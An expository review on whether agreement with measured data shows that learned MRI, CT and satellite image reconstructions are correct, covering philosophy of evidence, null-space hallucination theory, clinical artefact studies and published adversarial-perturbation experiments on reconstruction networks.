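Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence counts for more when a theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. William Whewell thought successful predictions had special force. John Stuart Mill and, later, John Maynard Keynes held that it makes no difference whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence, because the logical relation between the two is the same.

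In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Maher used an example about coin tosses to argue that correct predictions are stronger evidence than matching results already seen. One person correctly predicts 99 tosses in a row, then predicts the hundredth. Another records the same 99 tosses after seeing them, then also predicts the hundredth. Their lists may be identical, but most people would trust the first person's last prediction far more. Her record suggests that she has a reliable method, while the other person's list would match the first 99 tosses whether or not he had one.

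A system that overwrites its predicted frequencies with the measured ones is like the second person. Its match at the sampled points is no reason to trust its predictions at the others. A network that predicted the measured values without seeing them would have a record like the first person's, although the comparison is imperfect because some parts of k-space are much harder to predict than others.

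Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, focuses on the quality of the test rather than on timing. She argues that data support a claim only if it has passed a severe test, meaning that the data agree with the claim and the procedure would very probably have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. When a system forces its output to fit the data, worse agreement is impossible, so by this standard the agreement is no evidence that the image is correct.

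Mayo accepts some evidence that was also used to construct the claim it supports. In one of her examples, someone adds up the test scores of a class and divides by the number of students. The resulting claim about the average necessarily fits the scores, but it is well supported because the procedure could hardly have produced a false average. A full MRI scan is similar. The computer calculates the image from all the points of k-space, so the image automatically fits the data. If there is little noise and the forward model is correct, no very different image would fit equally well, so the image must be nearly correct.

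The amount of freedom in a theory also explains why many people regard Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity, even though the data were old. By 1859 astronomers knew that the orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, or a group of smaller bodies, whose mass and orbit he could adjust to account for the difference. In 1915 Einstein obtained the right value from general relativity, which could easily have given another number because it had no constant he could adjust to fit the data.

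An image reconstruction can gain support in the same way if its prior leaves little freedom. Suppose again that the two toy pixels are always equal. Some image with equal pixels fits any single reading, so the fit does not test the assumption that the pixels are equal. John Worrall draws a similar distinction for scientific theories. Data that fix an adjustable quantity support one version of a theory over its other versions, but not the theory that all the versions share.

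If the instrument also reads a + b, the assumption and the first reading of 10 together predict a second reading of 6.67. A fit to both readings is informative even if a computer searched for it, because the search could have failed. In the digit experiments of Bora and colleagues, the search could adjust only 20 numbers to fit 100 or more measurements, so a good fit was hard to achieve. But the network could still have produced a wrong digit that fitted the measurements.

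A correction step can defeat even this kind of test. If the network returns (3, 3), an exact correction for the single reading of 10 gives (3.2, 3.4), which fits the data but breaks the assumption that the pixels are equal. The residual could not have exposed a mistake, but the broken assumption shows that the network's image conflicted with the reading. For a real scan, the corresponding check is whether the corrected image still looks like a possible knee, and a realistic false feature would pass that check too.

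## Which errors pass the check in ordinary use?

An error passes the check if it changes the predicted measurements by so little that noise could explain the difference. The residual can't show how common or serious such errors are, so researchers look for them by comparing outputs with known objects.

### Splitting an error in two

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, divide the error of an image into a part that the measurements could have corrected and a part that they could not. Suppose the true toy image is (6, 2), the reading of a + 2b is 10, and a system returns (2, 3). The total error is (−4, 1), which is the sum of two perpendicular pieces:

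(−4, 1) = (−0.4, −0.8) + (−3.6, 1.8)

The piece (−0.4, −0.8) lies along the measured direction, (1, 2), and accounts for the whole residual of 2. The other piece is four and a half times as large, but it lies in the null space, so it adds nothing to the residual.

For a real scan, each piece is an image, which Bhadra and colleagues call a hallucination map. They can compute the measured map for any patient, because a traditional reconstruction from the same data shows what the measured part should look like, but computing the null-space map requires the true object. Their definition also lets weakly measured directions count as part of the null space if noise would make estimates of them too unstable.

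The null-space map is blank wherever a method adds nothing of its own. The least-energy image, (2, 4), contains no hallucination by this definition, although it is 4.5 away from (6, 2). This fits the ordinary meaning of the word, since the method has invented nothing, but an image without hallucinations can still be badly wrong.

Bhadra and colleagues applied the maps to simulated single-coil MRI with an acceleration factor of 3. They trained a U-Net, a common type of network that turns one image into another, on 2,500 brain images of adults. They tested it on 69 other adult images and on 69 images from a study of children who had epilepsy surgery, taken with different scanners. For comparison, they used two methods that need no training images. Total variation penalises differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and deep image prior fits an untrained network to the measurements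 of a single scan.

In each output, they selected the regions where the null-space map showed large, coherent errors and scored how similar those regions were to the true image, with 1 being a perfect match. The table gives the median scores.

| Method | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

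On adult brains, training gave the U-Net a clear advantage in the null space, the part of the image that the scanner had not measured. On children's brains the advantage disappeared, and in at least one case the U-Net produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not. The comparison is rough because each method has its own error regions and the scanner was simplified. But a data-consistency layer would not have helped with these errors, because they lie in the null space.

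### Which false details can a consistent method add?

Bhadra and colleagues describe errors that have already happened, while Iagaru and colleagues prove limits on the errors that can happen when a method's outputs always pass the check.

Iagaru and colleagues define a hallucination as the wrong transfer of a detail. A detail, written x_det, is any change to an image, such as an extra blood vessel or a missing cyst. A method hallucinates the detail on an object x if it is given data from x and returns the false image x + x_det. The false image must be realistic, and for every noise pattern in some set, the output must be within a distance η of the false image and at least η away from the true one. They call η the size of the hallucination. If a system returns several images for one scan, all of them must be close to the false image, so the definition covers systematic errors but not a single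 stray output.

The distance can be measured only inside a chosen region of the image. Iagaru and colleagues did this in their experiments because a small lesion hardly affects an average over 100,000 pixels.

Their first result limits the trace that a false detail can leave in the data. If the noise is always smaller than ε and the method is consistent, then

‖f(x + x_det) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

The actual data are within ε of f(x), because x produced them, and within ε of f(x + x_det), because the output passed the check. The two predictions are therefore at most 2ε apart.

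With noise of up to 0.5 in the toy example, a false detail can change the predicted reading by at most 1. If the true image is (6, 2) and noise raises the reading from 10 to 10.5, a consistent system may return (7, 2), whose predicted reading is 11, but never (8, 2), whose predicted reading is 12. It can also return (2, 4), because that image has the same predicted reading as the true one. The check limits only a false detail's effect on the data, so a detail of any size can pass if it has little or no effect.

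A false detail can be no larger than the diameter of the feasible set, because the true object and the false image both fit the data and so both belong to that set. With non-negative pixels and an exact reading of 10, no false detail can exceed 11.2. For real images, one can only estimate the diameter from a sample of possible objects. The sample may miss the most distant pair, so the estimate is usually too low to serve as a guaranteed upper limit.

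Iagaru and colleagues also prove that some hallucinations are unavoidable. Suppose a consistent method returns one realistic image for each scan, or several that are close together. Then for any size below half the diameter of the feasible set, there is a possible object on which the method hallucinates a detail of that size. In the toy example, the safest output is (5, 2.5), but if the truth is (10, 0), the method has wrongly transferred the detail (−5, 2.5), of size 5.6. The same holds for a realistic method that is very stable, meaning that noise hardly changes its output. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks stable, therefore offers no protection against these errors.

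The theorem proves that such an object exists, but it gives no error rate, and the object may be rare. If nearly all patients resemble the output and only a few resemble the far end of the feasible set, the method will usually be right.

Another of their theorems links each hallucination to an accurate reconstruction. A system that returns (6, 2) for a reading of 10 is right when the truth is (6, 2), so it hallucinates when the truth is (2, 4). In general, for details at least twice the size η, a consistent method hallucinates x_det on x if and only if it reconstructs x + x_det accurately from suitably noisy data. One can therefore look for hallucinations without the true object by simulating measurements of the system's own output, checking that the system returns the same image again, and then searching for a different realistic object that would have produced nearly the same data.

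### Digits, brains and buildings

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory first on handwritten digits. They blurred each digit, shrank it from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, and trained networks to restore it. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images but still counted them as possible objects. One network learned from noiseless data, and two others from data with noise of size 0.3 and 0.6.

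No two digits in the collection have exactly the same shrunken version, so each can be identified from its shrunken version when there is no noise. In that case, the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including kinds absent from its training data. But the closest shrunken digits are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 can hide the difference. The network trained at that noise level hallucinated on some of the 100 digits, and the one trained at 0.6 did so more often and more severely. Every output from these two networks passed the check.

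In one example, the network trained at 0.6 turned a 4 into a 9. Where the two digits differ, the output was off by 0.90 per pixel, compared with 0.37 for a 7 that the network restored correctly. The researchers then shrank the false 9 and gave it back to the network with 50 different noise patterns, and the network returned a 9 every time. It was reliable on real nines, but it also turned a 4 with nearly the same data into a 9.

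Brain scans are harder to study because two patients rarely produce nearly identical data. Iagaru and colleagues searched simulated single-coil data from more than 16,500 brain slices, at an acceleration factor of 8, and found no pair close enough. They therefore made their own pairs by taking a detail from one scan, removing the part of it that would have changed the measurements, and blending the rest into another scan.

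If the altered scan looks realistic, the measurements do not determine whether the detail is there. If removing the measured part has badly distorted the detail, a method whose output agrees with the measurements could not have invented it in its original form.

In this way they added and removed blood vessels, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity), and added a cyst of the pineal gland. All of the altered scans looked realistic. A U-Net returned nearly the same images for the altered data as for the original, without the new details. If the scan with the cyst had shown the patient's true anatomy, the network would have missed the cyst and still passed the check. Much of a larger mass, however, lay in the measured part. What remained looked quite unlike the original mass, although it was unclear whether it could be real tissue.

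The U-Net's errors were also very stable. For one anomaly, the researchers reconstructed the altered data once without added noise and ten times with it. All 11 outputs lacked the anomaly. They varied by only about 1% of their distance from the image that contained it, so repeating the reconstruction would not have revealed that anything was missing.

To compare the network's error with the theoretical minimum, the researchers replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs after discarding unsuitable ones. For each pair, they took the larger of the network's two possible errors. The smallest value this could take is half the distance between the two candidates. The network seldom reached that minimum, but its error was of the same order of magnitude. It usually returned an image that matched neither candidate. Nobody knew the right noise level for this problem, so the researchers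 had to choose the signal-to-noise limits for counting an output as consistent, and tighter limits would have failed more outputs.

In the third set of experiments, a diffusion model enlarged satellite images from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. Changing buildings from good to poor condition barely changed the coarse image, so no method can determine their condition from that image alone. An attempt to erase a group of houses only blurred them, because the coarse image recorded much of their shape. Any method whose output agrees with the coarse image must therefore put something similar in the same place.

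An automatic search also worked here. Iagaru and colleagues cut 179 images into more than 160,000 patches, each 40 metres across, and looked for different patches with nearly the same coarse version. In a random sample of 1,000 patches, the network's worst error was often close to the minimum of half the diameter, which suggests that it tended to produce a blurry compromise between the possibilities. However, because the search treated every patch separately, it allowed combinations such as farmland in the middle of a forest. The surrounding scene would make some of these very unlikely, so the true ambiguity may be smaller than the search implies.

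### Errors in clinical scans

The pasted cysts show that a serious error can pass the check, but not how often this happens. Evidence from hospitals is closer to ordinary use. Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve Boost* page describes a commercial product that uses a trained network to turn raw MRI data into images, and advertises a complete knee examination in two minutes. In an *American Journal of Neuroradiology* study that Iagaru and colleagues quote, Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated brain scans made with this product to standard scans.

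The accelerated images were of good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of the accelerated sequences (the series of images that make up an examination) were at least as good overall as the standard ones. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined.

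Iagaru and colleagues conclude from this that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but the figures support a weaker claim. MRI artefacts include bands, ghost images and blur as well as false anatomy, so 84.8% is not a hallucination rate. The scanner also collected data differently for the accelerated scans than for the standard ones, so some of the artefacts may come from the faster scan rather than the network. The quoted results include no residuals, so they don't show how many of the artefacts would have passed the check.

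In two of the patients, the accelerated images had new marks in the temporal lobes that a doctor could have mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that very high acceleration may create false lesions or make real ones disappear. This fits the theory, since skipping more of k-space enlarges the null space.

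### Counting errors against a reference

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a systematic way to find such errors. The method cuts an output and a reference image made from a full scan into small matching patches, then calculates how well each pair agrees at each level of detail, from coarse shapes to fine texture. Agreement normally fades at the finest level, where noise dominates, so the method flags a patch if agreement fades at a coarser level than it should.

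Someone has to set the sFRC threshold. For CT, Kc and colleagues marked hallucinations in five images after consulting a medical officer, then set the threshold so that sFRC would flag errors of the same kinds.

They then tested two generative networks that enlarge CT images fourfold. Both had been trained on smoothly processed images. The test set was 188 images of one patient, in a smooth version and a sharp version of a kind the networks had not been trained on. Each version of the set contained 12,032 patches.

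| Method | Flagged, smooth images | Flagged, sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN, a more advanced network | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Both networks did worse on the unfamiliar images. SR-WGAN scored better than SRGAN on two standard measures of image quality, but sFRC flagged more of its patches. Kc and colleagues say the extra flags could reflect either more hallucinations or more false alarms. Some of the errors could mislead a doctor. In one image, SRGAN drew two loops of bowel where the reference had one. In another, it rendered fat as air, and radiologists learn to look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

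Kc and colleagues' term for these percentages, "hallucination rates", is too narrow, because the method evidently flags blurred and missing details as well as false ones. Interpolation, in the first row of the table, has by far the highest rate even though it invents no anatomy.

Their MRI test shows that an image can fit the measured data perfectly and contain many errors of this broader kind. The test used four of the children's brain scans from the data of Bhadra and colleagues. An inverse Fourier transform that sets the skipped points of k-space to zero reproduces every measured value by construction. At an acceleration factor of 3, sFRC flagged 60 of the 196 patches (31%) in images made this way, compared with 2 patches when the data were nearly complete. It flagged 43 patches from the U-Net trained on adults and 42 from total variation, so the trained network again had no advantage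 on unfamiliar brains.

sFRC also misses errors. The areas it flagged mostly overlapped with the null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues, partly because Kc and colleagues had tuned sFRC to match those maps on a fifth scan. Both methods missed a region where the brain's folds and grey matter thickness were wrong. In a U-Net image, sFRC found a missing fold that the null-space map had missed.

The count also depends on sFRC's settings. Kc and colleagues examined a CT image reconstructed from 36 viewing angles by PAIL, a method that combines a learned prior with constraints from CT physics. sFRC flagged nothing at one setting, but a stricter setting with smaller patches flagged several regions, and a comparison with the full scan confirmed distorted bowel and false dark bands. sFRC needs a full scan for reference, so it is suited to evaluating a method before hospitals adopt it but cannot check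 the image of a patient who has had only the fast scan.

### When the forward model is wrong

Bhadra and colleagues also added an error to the simulated MRI measurements themselves, by randomly shifting the phase of the k-space readings. This imitated a scanner that does not behave as the forward model assumes. In one example, the same false structure appeared in the images reconstructed with the U-Net, total variation and deep image prior. It was absent from the null-space maps, because no prior had caused it.

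Methods with different priors may still share a wrong forward model, which limits what their agreement can prove. This applies to the agreement on the Event Horizon Telescope's ring. Repeating the reconstruction does not help much either. When Bhadra and colleagues averaged 100 reconstructions with new random noise each time but the same phase errors, clusters of the false structures remained.

The fault may not show up in the residual, because with a single coil, every set of readings, even a faulty one, has an image that fits it exactly. An image that reproduces the phase errors therefore passes the check.

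A wrong forward model can be detected only when there are more measurements than the image can be adjusted to fit. Suppose an instrument is meant to measure a + 2b, a + b and a, with noise of at most 0.5 in each reading, but it really measures a + 3b instead of a + 2b. If the true image is (4, 3), the readings without noise would be 13, 7 and 4. Under the assumed model, no image comes within 0.5 of all three, so every output fails the check, which shows that something is wrong.

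Several repairs would restore agreement:

| Repair | Image that then fits |
|---|---|
| Distrust the reading of 13 | (4, 3) |
| Distrust the reading of 7 | (4, 4.5) |
| Distrust the reading of 4 | (1, 6) |
| Raise the noise limit to 0.75 | (3.25, 4.5) |

Only the first repair gives the true image, but the three readings give no reason to prefer it. As Duhem and Quine's holism implies, one can always keep the output, the forward model or the noise model by changing one of the others. The last repair is the most tempting in practice, since an engineer who sees too many failures can assume more noise.

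Besides taking readings from a patient, engineers can scan a test object whose shape they know. If the instrument reads 13 for an object known to be (4, 3), the rule a + 2b is wrong, because it gives 10. Quine's point still holds in principle, because the record of the test object could also be wrong, but that is far less likely than an error in an untested rule. This calibration doesn't detect faults that arise with a particular patient, such as movement during the scan.

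Sometimes only the manufacturer can run the check. Kc and colleagues note that developers may lack a scan's full settings or the matrix that describes the scanner. Without these, they cannot calculate the measurements that an output implies.

### What the check does catch

If the forward model and the noise limit are right, the check catches every false detail that changes the predicted measurements by more than 2ε. This holds for any network and any object, however unfamiliar. The large mass in the brain scan and the group of houses in the satellite image both had a substantial effect on the data, so a method that invented the mass or completely erased the houses would have failed the check.

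SRGAN's false air is a similar case if it is large enough. Shrinking a CT image fourfold replaces each block of 16 pixels with a single value. Air absorbs much less radiation than fat, so if false air fills a whole block, shrinking the output again gives a clearly different value for that block. If the false air covers only a few pixels, the result depends on the shrinking method. Averaging dilutes the error, and keeping only one pixel from each block can miss it entirely.

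The check can also show roughly where an output has gone wrong. The measured map of Bhadra and colleagues displays the mismatch as an image, so a doctor could see whether it lies near the suspected lesion. A clear mismatch there is a reason to distrust the lesion, or to suspect that the patient moved. A blank map is less informative, but the pasting test of Iagaru and colleagues can then help determine whether the lesion came from the data or the prior. If removing the lesion without changing the data leaves an obviously impossible image, the data support the lesion, but if it leaves an ordinary healthy brain, the lesion may have come from the prior.

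## What does the check show when inputs are adversarial?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to damage the output as much as possible. The person calculating it may be an attacker, but is more often a researcher looking for a system's worst behaviour. Whether the residual reveals the damage depends on how the perturbation causes it.

### How a small change does damage

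The object itself may change within the null space. If the true toy image changes from (6, 2) to (2, 4), the data stay the same. A system that returned (6, 2) before will therefore return it again, and no check against the data can detect the change.

A change in the data small enough to pass for noise can also move the output a long way while the output still fits. This can happen when an instrument measures some direction weakly. If a direction has a singular value of 0.01, changing the data by 0.01 moves an exactly fitting answer by 0.01/0.01 = 1. The jump from (6, 2) to (10, 0) in the toy example with two readings happened this way.

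A network can cause the same kind of jump even if no direction is weakly measured, when the part of the image it adds is too sensitive to the data. Suppose a network returns (6, 2) when a + 2b is measured as 10, but (0.1, 5) when it is measured as 10.1. Each output fits its measurement exactly, but the two outputs are 6.6 apart. In single-coil MRI, a perfectly fitting output can jump only in this way, because the scanner records each wave pattern either at full strength or not at all.

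Finally, a perturbation may drive the output away from the data. The residual then rises, and the check can object.

| What happens | Output | Residual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object changes from (6, 2) to (2, 4) | (6, 2) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Noise shifts a weakly measured direction | (10, 0) | 0 | 4.5 |
| The reading shifts to 10.1 and the network fills the null space differently | (0.1, 5) | 0 | 6.6 |
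| The reading shifts to 10.1 and the network ignores it | (9, 4) | 6.9 | 3.6 |

The true image is (6, 2) in the last three rows. The check rejects only (9, 4), the most accurate of the four outputs.

Random noise seldom does as much harm as an adversary can. An MRI slice of 256 by 256 pixels, with a quarter of k-space sampled, has 16,384 measurements. If each has a random error of typical size s, the total size of the noise is about √16,384 × s = 128s. But the noise in any given direction is typically only about s, and Gaussian noise exceeds 4s in that direction about three times in 100,000. An adversary adding noise of the same total size can put all 128s in the most harmful direction. A system can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against adversarial noise of the same size.

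### The first experiments

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, a 2019 preprint that the journal *PNAS* published in 2020, Antun, Renna and colleagues looked for such failures in six networks. For an image x with measurements y = Ax, they searched for a small change r to the image that made

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible, where f is the network. For one network, AUTOMAP, they changed the measurements directly instead.

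They ran two other kinds of test. In one, they added clearly visible details to an image, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they appeared in the output. In the other, they gave a network more or fewer measurements than it had been trained on. The table summarises the results they describe.

| Network | Scan | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
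|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of k-space | severe damage | kept | does not allow the test |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | severe damage | kept | better images |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15%, 15 coils | severe damage | partly lost | no improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | not described | badly blurred | worse images |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | moderate damage | not described | worse images |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | not described | none visible | much worse images |

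For Deep MRI, the strongest perturbation produced an image that a doctor would dismiss at once. The weakest was invisible when added to the original, but the output contained errors that were hard to recognise as artefacts. For AUTOMAP, both the perturbations and the damage they caused looked like ordinary noise, but a small heart the researchers had drawn in the brain image gradually disappeared.

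Antun and colleagues present these results as images and plot peak signal-to-noise ratio for the tests with more measurements. They do not give residuals, so one has to infer from the designs what the check would probably have shown.

Deep MRI is a version of the cascade by Schlemper and colleagues. Its data-consistency layers probably keep its outputs in close, though not exact, agreement with the measurements. The network was still highly unstable, so these layers did not prevent the damage, and they probably made the damaged images harder to reject.

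Ell 50 lost all the added text and symbols. Antun and colleagues ran a sparse method on the same data to make sure that a failure came from the network and not from the problem itself. If the sparse method recovers the text, the text must have left a trace in the data, so an output without it should leave a residual. The check would then catch the error if the trace exceeded the noise.

The tests with more measurements matter because some scanners let the operator change the amount of sampling for each scan. Each network had been trained for one sampling rate, and most did no better or got worse with extra data, whereas a traditional method normally improves. The residual might well have exposed this failure too, since a network that makes poor use of the extra measurements is unlikely to match them.

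Antun and colleagues suggest that a harmful perturbation could come from a patient's slight movement, a faulty machine or ordinary noise. They also accept that large statistical tests might show that such artefacts are infrequent. Their search shows how bad an output can be, but doesn't estimate how often a hospital would see one.

### Why accuracy can force instability

*The troublesome kernel* gives a mathematical explanation. Gottschling and colleagues first released it in 2020 and published the final version in *SIAM Review*. Its central argument uses only two images.

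Let Ψ be any continuous method, and let x and x′ be two images whose noiseless measurements are at most η apart. Suppose that Ψ reconstructs both with an error below η. Going from x to x′ by way of the two outputs cannot be shorter than going directly, so

‖x − x′‖ < η + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + η

The outputs must therefore be more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, although the data differ by at most η. Somewhere the method amplifies a change in its input by at least

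(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

The more accurately a network reconstructs two very different images with similar readings, the less stable it can be. For example, the images (6, 2) and (0.1, 5) give readings of 10 and 10.1. A network that reconstructs both to within 0.1 must change its output by at least 6.4 when the reading changes by 0.1, an amplification of 64. If the readings were only 0.01 apart and the errors below 0.01, the amplification would be about 660.

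The same network also hallucinates. If the true image is (6, 2) and noise raises the reading from 10 to 10.1, the network returns an image within 0.1 of (0.1, 5). The reading predicted from that image differs from the measured one by at most about 0.2, which is within the noise limit of 0.5, so the check accepts the image.

The proof doesn't depend on how the method works, so it also covers networks with data-consistency layers and methods that don't use learning. A network can end up in this position just by fitting two training images that have nearly the same data. Gottschling and colleagues add that inconsistent performance causes the same problem. If a method is right about one image and badly wrong about another with nearly the same data, its output must again change sharply between them.

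A method can instead be stable at the expense of accuracy. One that returns the midpoint, (3.05, 3.5), for both readings hardly reacts to noise and passes the check, but its output is 3.3 away from either image. In an experiment based on earlier work, Gottschling and colleagues trained three copies of a network called ItNet on the same images with about 17% of k-space, using noiseless data for one, slightly noisy data for another and very noisy data for the third. The copies trained on noisier data were more stable but less accurate.

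The midpoint may not look like a real image, and requiring realism makes the conflict worse. Suppose that only whole-number images are realistic. A system that must fit the data can return (2, 4) until the reading reaches 10.5. By 10.6 it must have switched to an image with a predicted reading of 11, and the nearest is (3, 4). However gradually the reading changes, the output jumps by at least 1 at some point. An image in between, such as (2.5, 4), would avoid the jump but would not be realistic. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) examines a conflict of this type in methods that always return the same image for the same data.

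### False details without any instability

A stable network can also put a false detail into an image. Gottschling and colleagues simulated an MRI scan with an acceleration factor of 5 and trained a network to recover one brain image containing two artificial details, drawings of a thumb and Mickey Mouse. They constructed the Mickey Mouse to lie in the null space, while the thumb had a large effect on the measurements.

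Given data from the same brain without either detail, the network's output included the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The network had learned to add the mouse, and the data were the same with and without it, so the network could hardly have left it out. In a CT simulation with 50 angles, another network likewise added the word "SIAM" to an image that should not have contained it, although the word did slightly change the data.

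Their theorem for this effect allows the detail to leave faint traces in the measurements. Suppose that the detail changes the measurements by at most δ, the noise is at most δ, and the network recovers the image with the detail to within δ. If the network never amplifies a change in its input by more than a factor of L, then its output for the image without the detail is within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the detail. A more stable network has a smaller L and therefore a tighter bound, so stability helps to preserve the error.

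High scores on test images do not exclude such errors. Gottschling and colleagues prove that for any stable method that is accurate on a finite set of images, there are larger classes of images in which the method nearly always adds a false detail to images outside that set. The finite set can include all the training and test images. One can build such a class by removing from each known image a detail that hardly affects the data. The theorem does not settle whether images of real brains or knees form such a class, which is a question about anatomy.

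They also prove that, given knowledge of one of these classes, an algorithm can construct a network for each measurement that accurately recovers every image in the class. Neither the training error nor the residual provides that knowledge.

### Can random noise do what an adversary does?

If one perturbation causes a large change in a continuous method's output, all sufficiently similar perturbations do too. The harmful perturbations therefore fill a small ball in the space of possible noise. Noise whose probability density is positive everywhere has a nonzero chance of landing in that ball and causing a large change. Gottschling and colleagues conclude from this that hallucinations and instabilities, if they occur, "are not rare events".

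That wording is stronger than the theorem, because a probability above zero could still be one in a billion. The paper also proves that, for any probability below one, some Gaussian noise with a small mean causes the jump with at least that probability. But the proof allows the mean to be nonzero, so the noise can be centred on a harmful perturbation. That would describe a scanner with a small systematic error that matches the perturbation, but not one whose errors average out to zero.

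In one example, ordinary noise with an average of zero made Deep MRI remove a feature of the image, and the result still looked realistic. In another, AUTOMAP was given noise whose average came from perturbations designed against a different image, and its outputs contained severe artefacts that no doctor would mistake for anatomy. The Deep MRI example shows that random noise can cause a convincing error, but neither example includes a failure rate.

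### When fitting the data lets the attack in

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, found a case where enforcing agreement with the measurements more strongly made a reconstruction more vulnerable.

They used knee scans from 15 coils with an acceleration factor of 4. Their main target was CG-SENSE, a traditional method with no learned part that looks for the image with the smallest residual. They calculated a perturbation against it in a single step, changing no pixel of the unprocessed input image by more than 1/255 of the brightest value. The change was invisible in that image, but the reconstruction visibly failed. The same perturbation also made two other traditional methods fail: GRAPPA, which fills in skipped points of k-space from their neighbours, and a sparse compressed-sensing method.

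The likely cause is that some changes to the image barely affect the measurements. Several coils record overlapping information, and where their sensitivities are similar, the equations that separate the overlapping parts of the image are nearly the same.

Zhang and colleagues then attacked an unrolled network, which alternates between a learned step and a data step. When they passed the perturbation through a single learned step, little changed. When they passed it through a single data step, the image degraded visibly. The step computes

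(EᴴE + μI)⁻¹(z + μu)

where E is the forward model, Eᴴ is its conjugate transpose, z is the unprocessed image, u is the result of the learned step and I leaves an image as it is. A change to z along a direction with singular value σ comes out multiplied by 1/(σ² + μ). With μ = 0.01, the factor is about 1 for a direction with σ = 1, but 50 for a direction with σ = 0.1. By working hard to match the data, the step turns a slight error in a weak direction into a large error in the image.

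Zhang and colleagues show their results as images and report no residuals, but for CG-SENSE one can calculate how the attack would affect the residual. Suppose the attack makes the smallest change to the measurements that produces their perturbation. If the search for the best fit runs to the end, its output fits this change exactly, and the residual is the same as before the attack. A check on the residual would therefore give the same result for the good image and the ruined one. Zhang and colleagues stopped the search after 10 rounds, so their actual residuals may have differed.

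The attack might not fit within a scanner's noise. Changing the unprocessed image by r along a direction with singular value σ requires changing the measurements by r/σ, which is ten times as large when σ = 0.1. An invisible change in the image can therefore require a considerable change in the data, which Zhang and colleagues do not compare with the noise level.

### A white line in knees and brains

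In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) tried to insert a particular false detail. They used fastMRI, a public collection of raw knee and brain scans, and two networks that others had trained on it. The networks were a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, an unrolled network.

The attack needs no reference scan. Its target for each scan was the network's normal output with a short white line drawn in the middle. The attack adjusted the k-space data in up to 150 small steps to find a change that would make the network draw the line itself and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The change to each value was limited to one millionth in the units of the data.

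The table compares the image before and after the attack. The input is the plain inverse Fourier transform of the data, and the output is the network's reconstruction. Similarity is structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and relative change is the size of the difference divided by the size of the image.

| Network and scans | Input, signal-to-noise | Output, signal-to-noise | Output, relative change | Output, similarity |
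|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knees, one coil | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, knees, several coils | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, brains, several coils | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, knees, several coils | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, brains, several coils | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.10 | 0.98 |

At 50 decibels, the typical error is about 0.3% of the brightest value, so nobody would notice the change to the inputs. The outputs changed much more, but by very different amounts. VarNet's brain images stayed close to the originals on average, while the U-Net's varied widely, with a mean similarity of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

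The damage often spread far beyond the line. Buğday and colleagues point to knee joints that changed shape and brain folds that did not exist. They consider many of these distortions biologically plausible.

It is harder to judge how often the attack inserted the line itself. Buğday and colleagues infer success from the final value of the average squared error they were minimising, which was almost always 10⁻⁸ or less. This error includes the area outside the line, so if it were truly negligible, the rest of the image would have hardly changed. Yet the U-Net's brain images changed by 76% on average. The error is probably so small because the pixel values are themselves tiny, perhaps around 10⁻⁴, which would make their squares around 10⁻⁸. The small error therefore does not show that the line usually appeared, although the experiment clearly shows that the networks are unstable.

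Buğday and colleagues compared outputs with one another and never with the measurements, so their results don't show whether the residual would have caught the altered images. It probably would have caught the worst U-Net results. The data hardly changed, so if the normal and altered outputs both fitted the data, nearly all of the difference between them would have to lie in weakly measured directions or the null space. Most of an image's energy lies in the centre of k-space, which scanners usually measure, and a very large change could hardly leave that region unchanged. The much smaller changes in VarNet's brain images could more easily lie in the unmeasured points, where the check can't detect them.

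The networks return images made of real numbers, while the measurements are complex numbers, which also record a phase. To calculate a residual, one would therefore have to supply the missing phase and the sensitivity of each coil. Errors in these would add to the residual of every image, attacked or not.

### Why image metrics missed the attack

Buğday and colleagues tested a way to detect the attack without a reference scan. They reconstructed each scan a second time with total variation, a traditional method that they expected to resist the attack, and compared the two images using signal-to-noise ratio, relative error and structural similarity. If attacked scans had shown clearly larger differences than normal ones, a hospital could have set a threshold to flag attacks.

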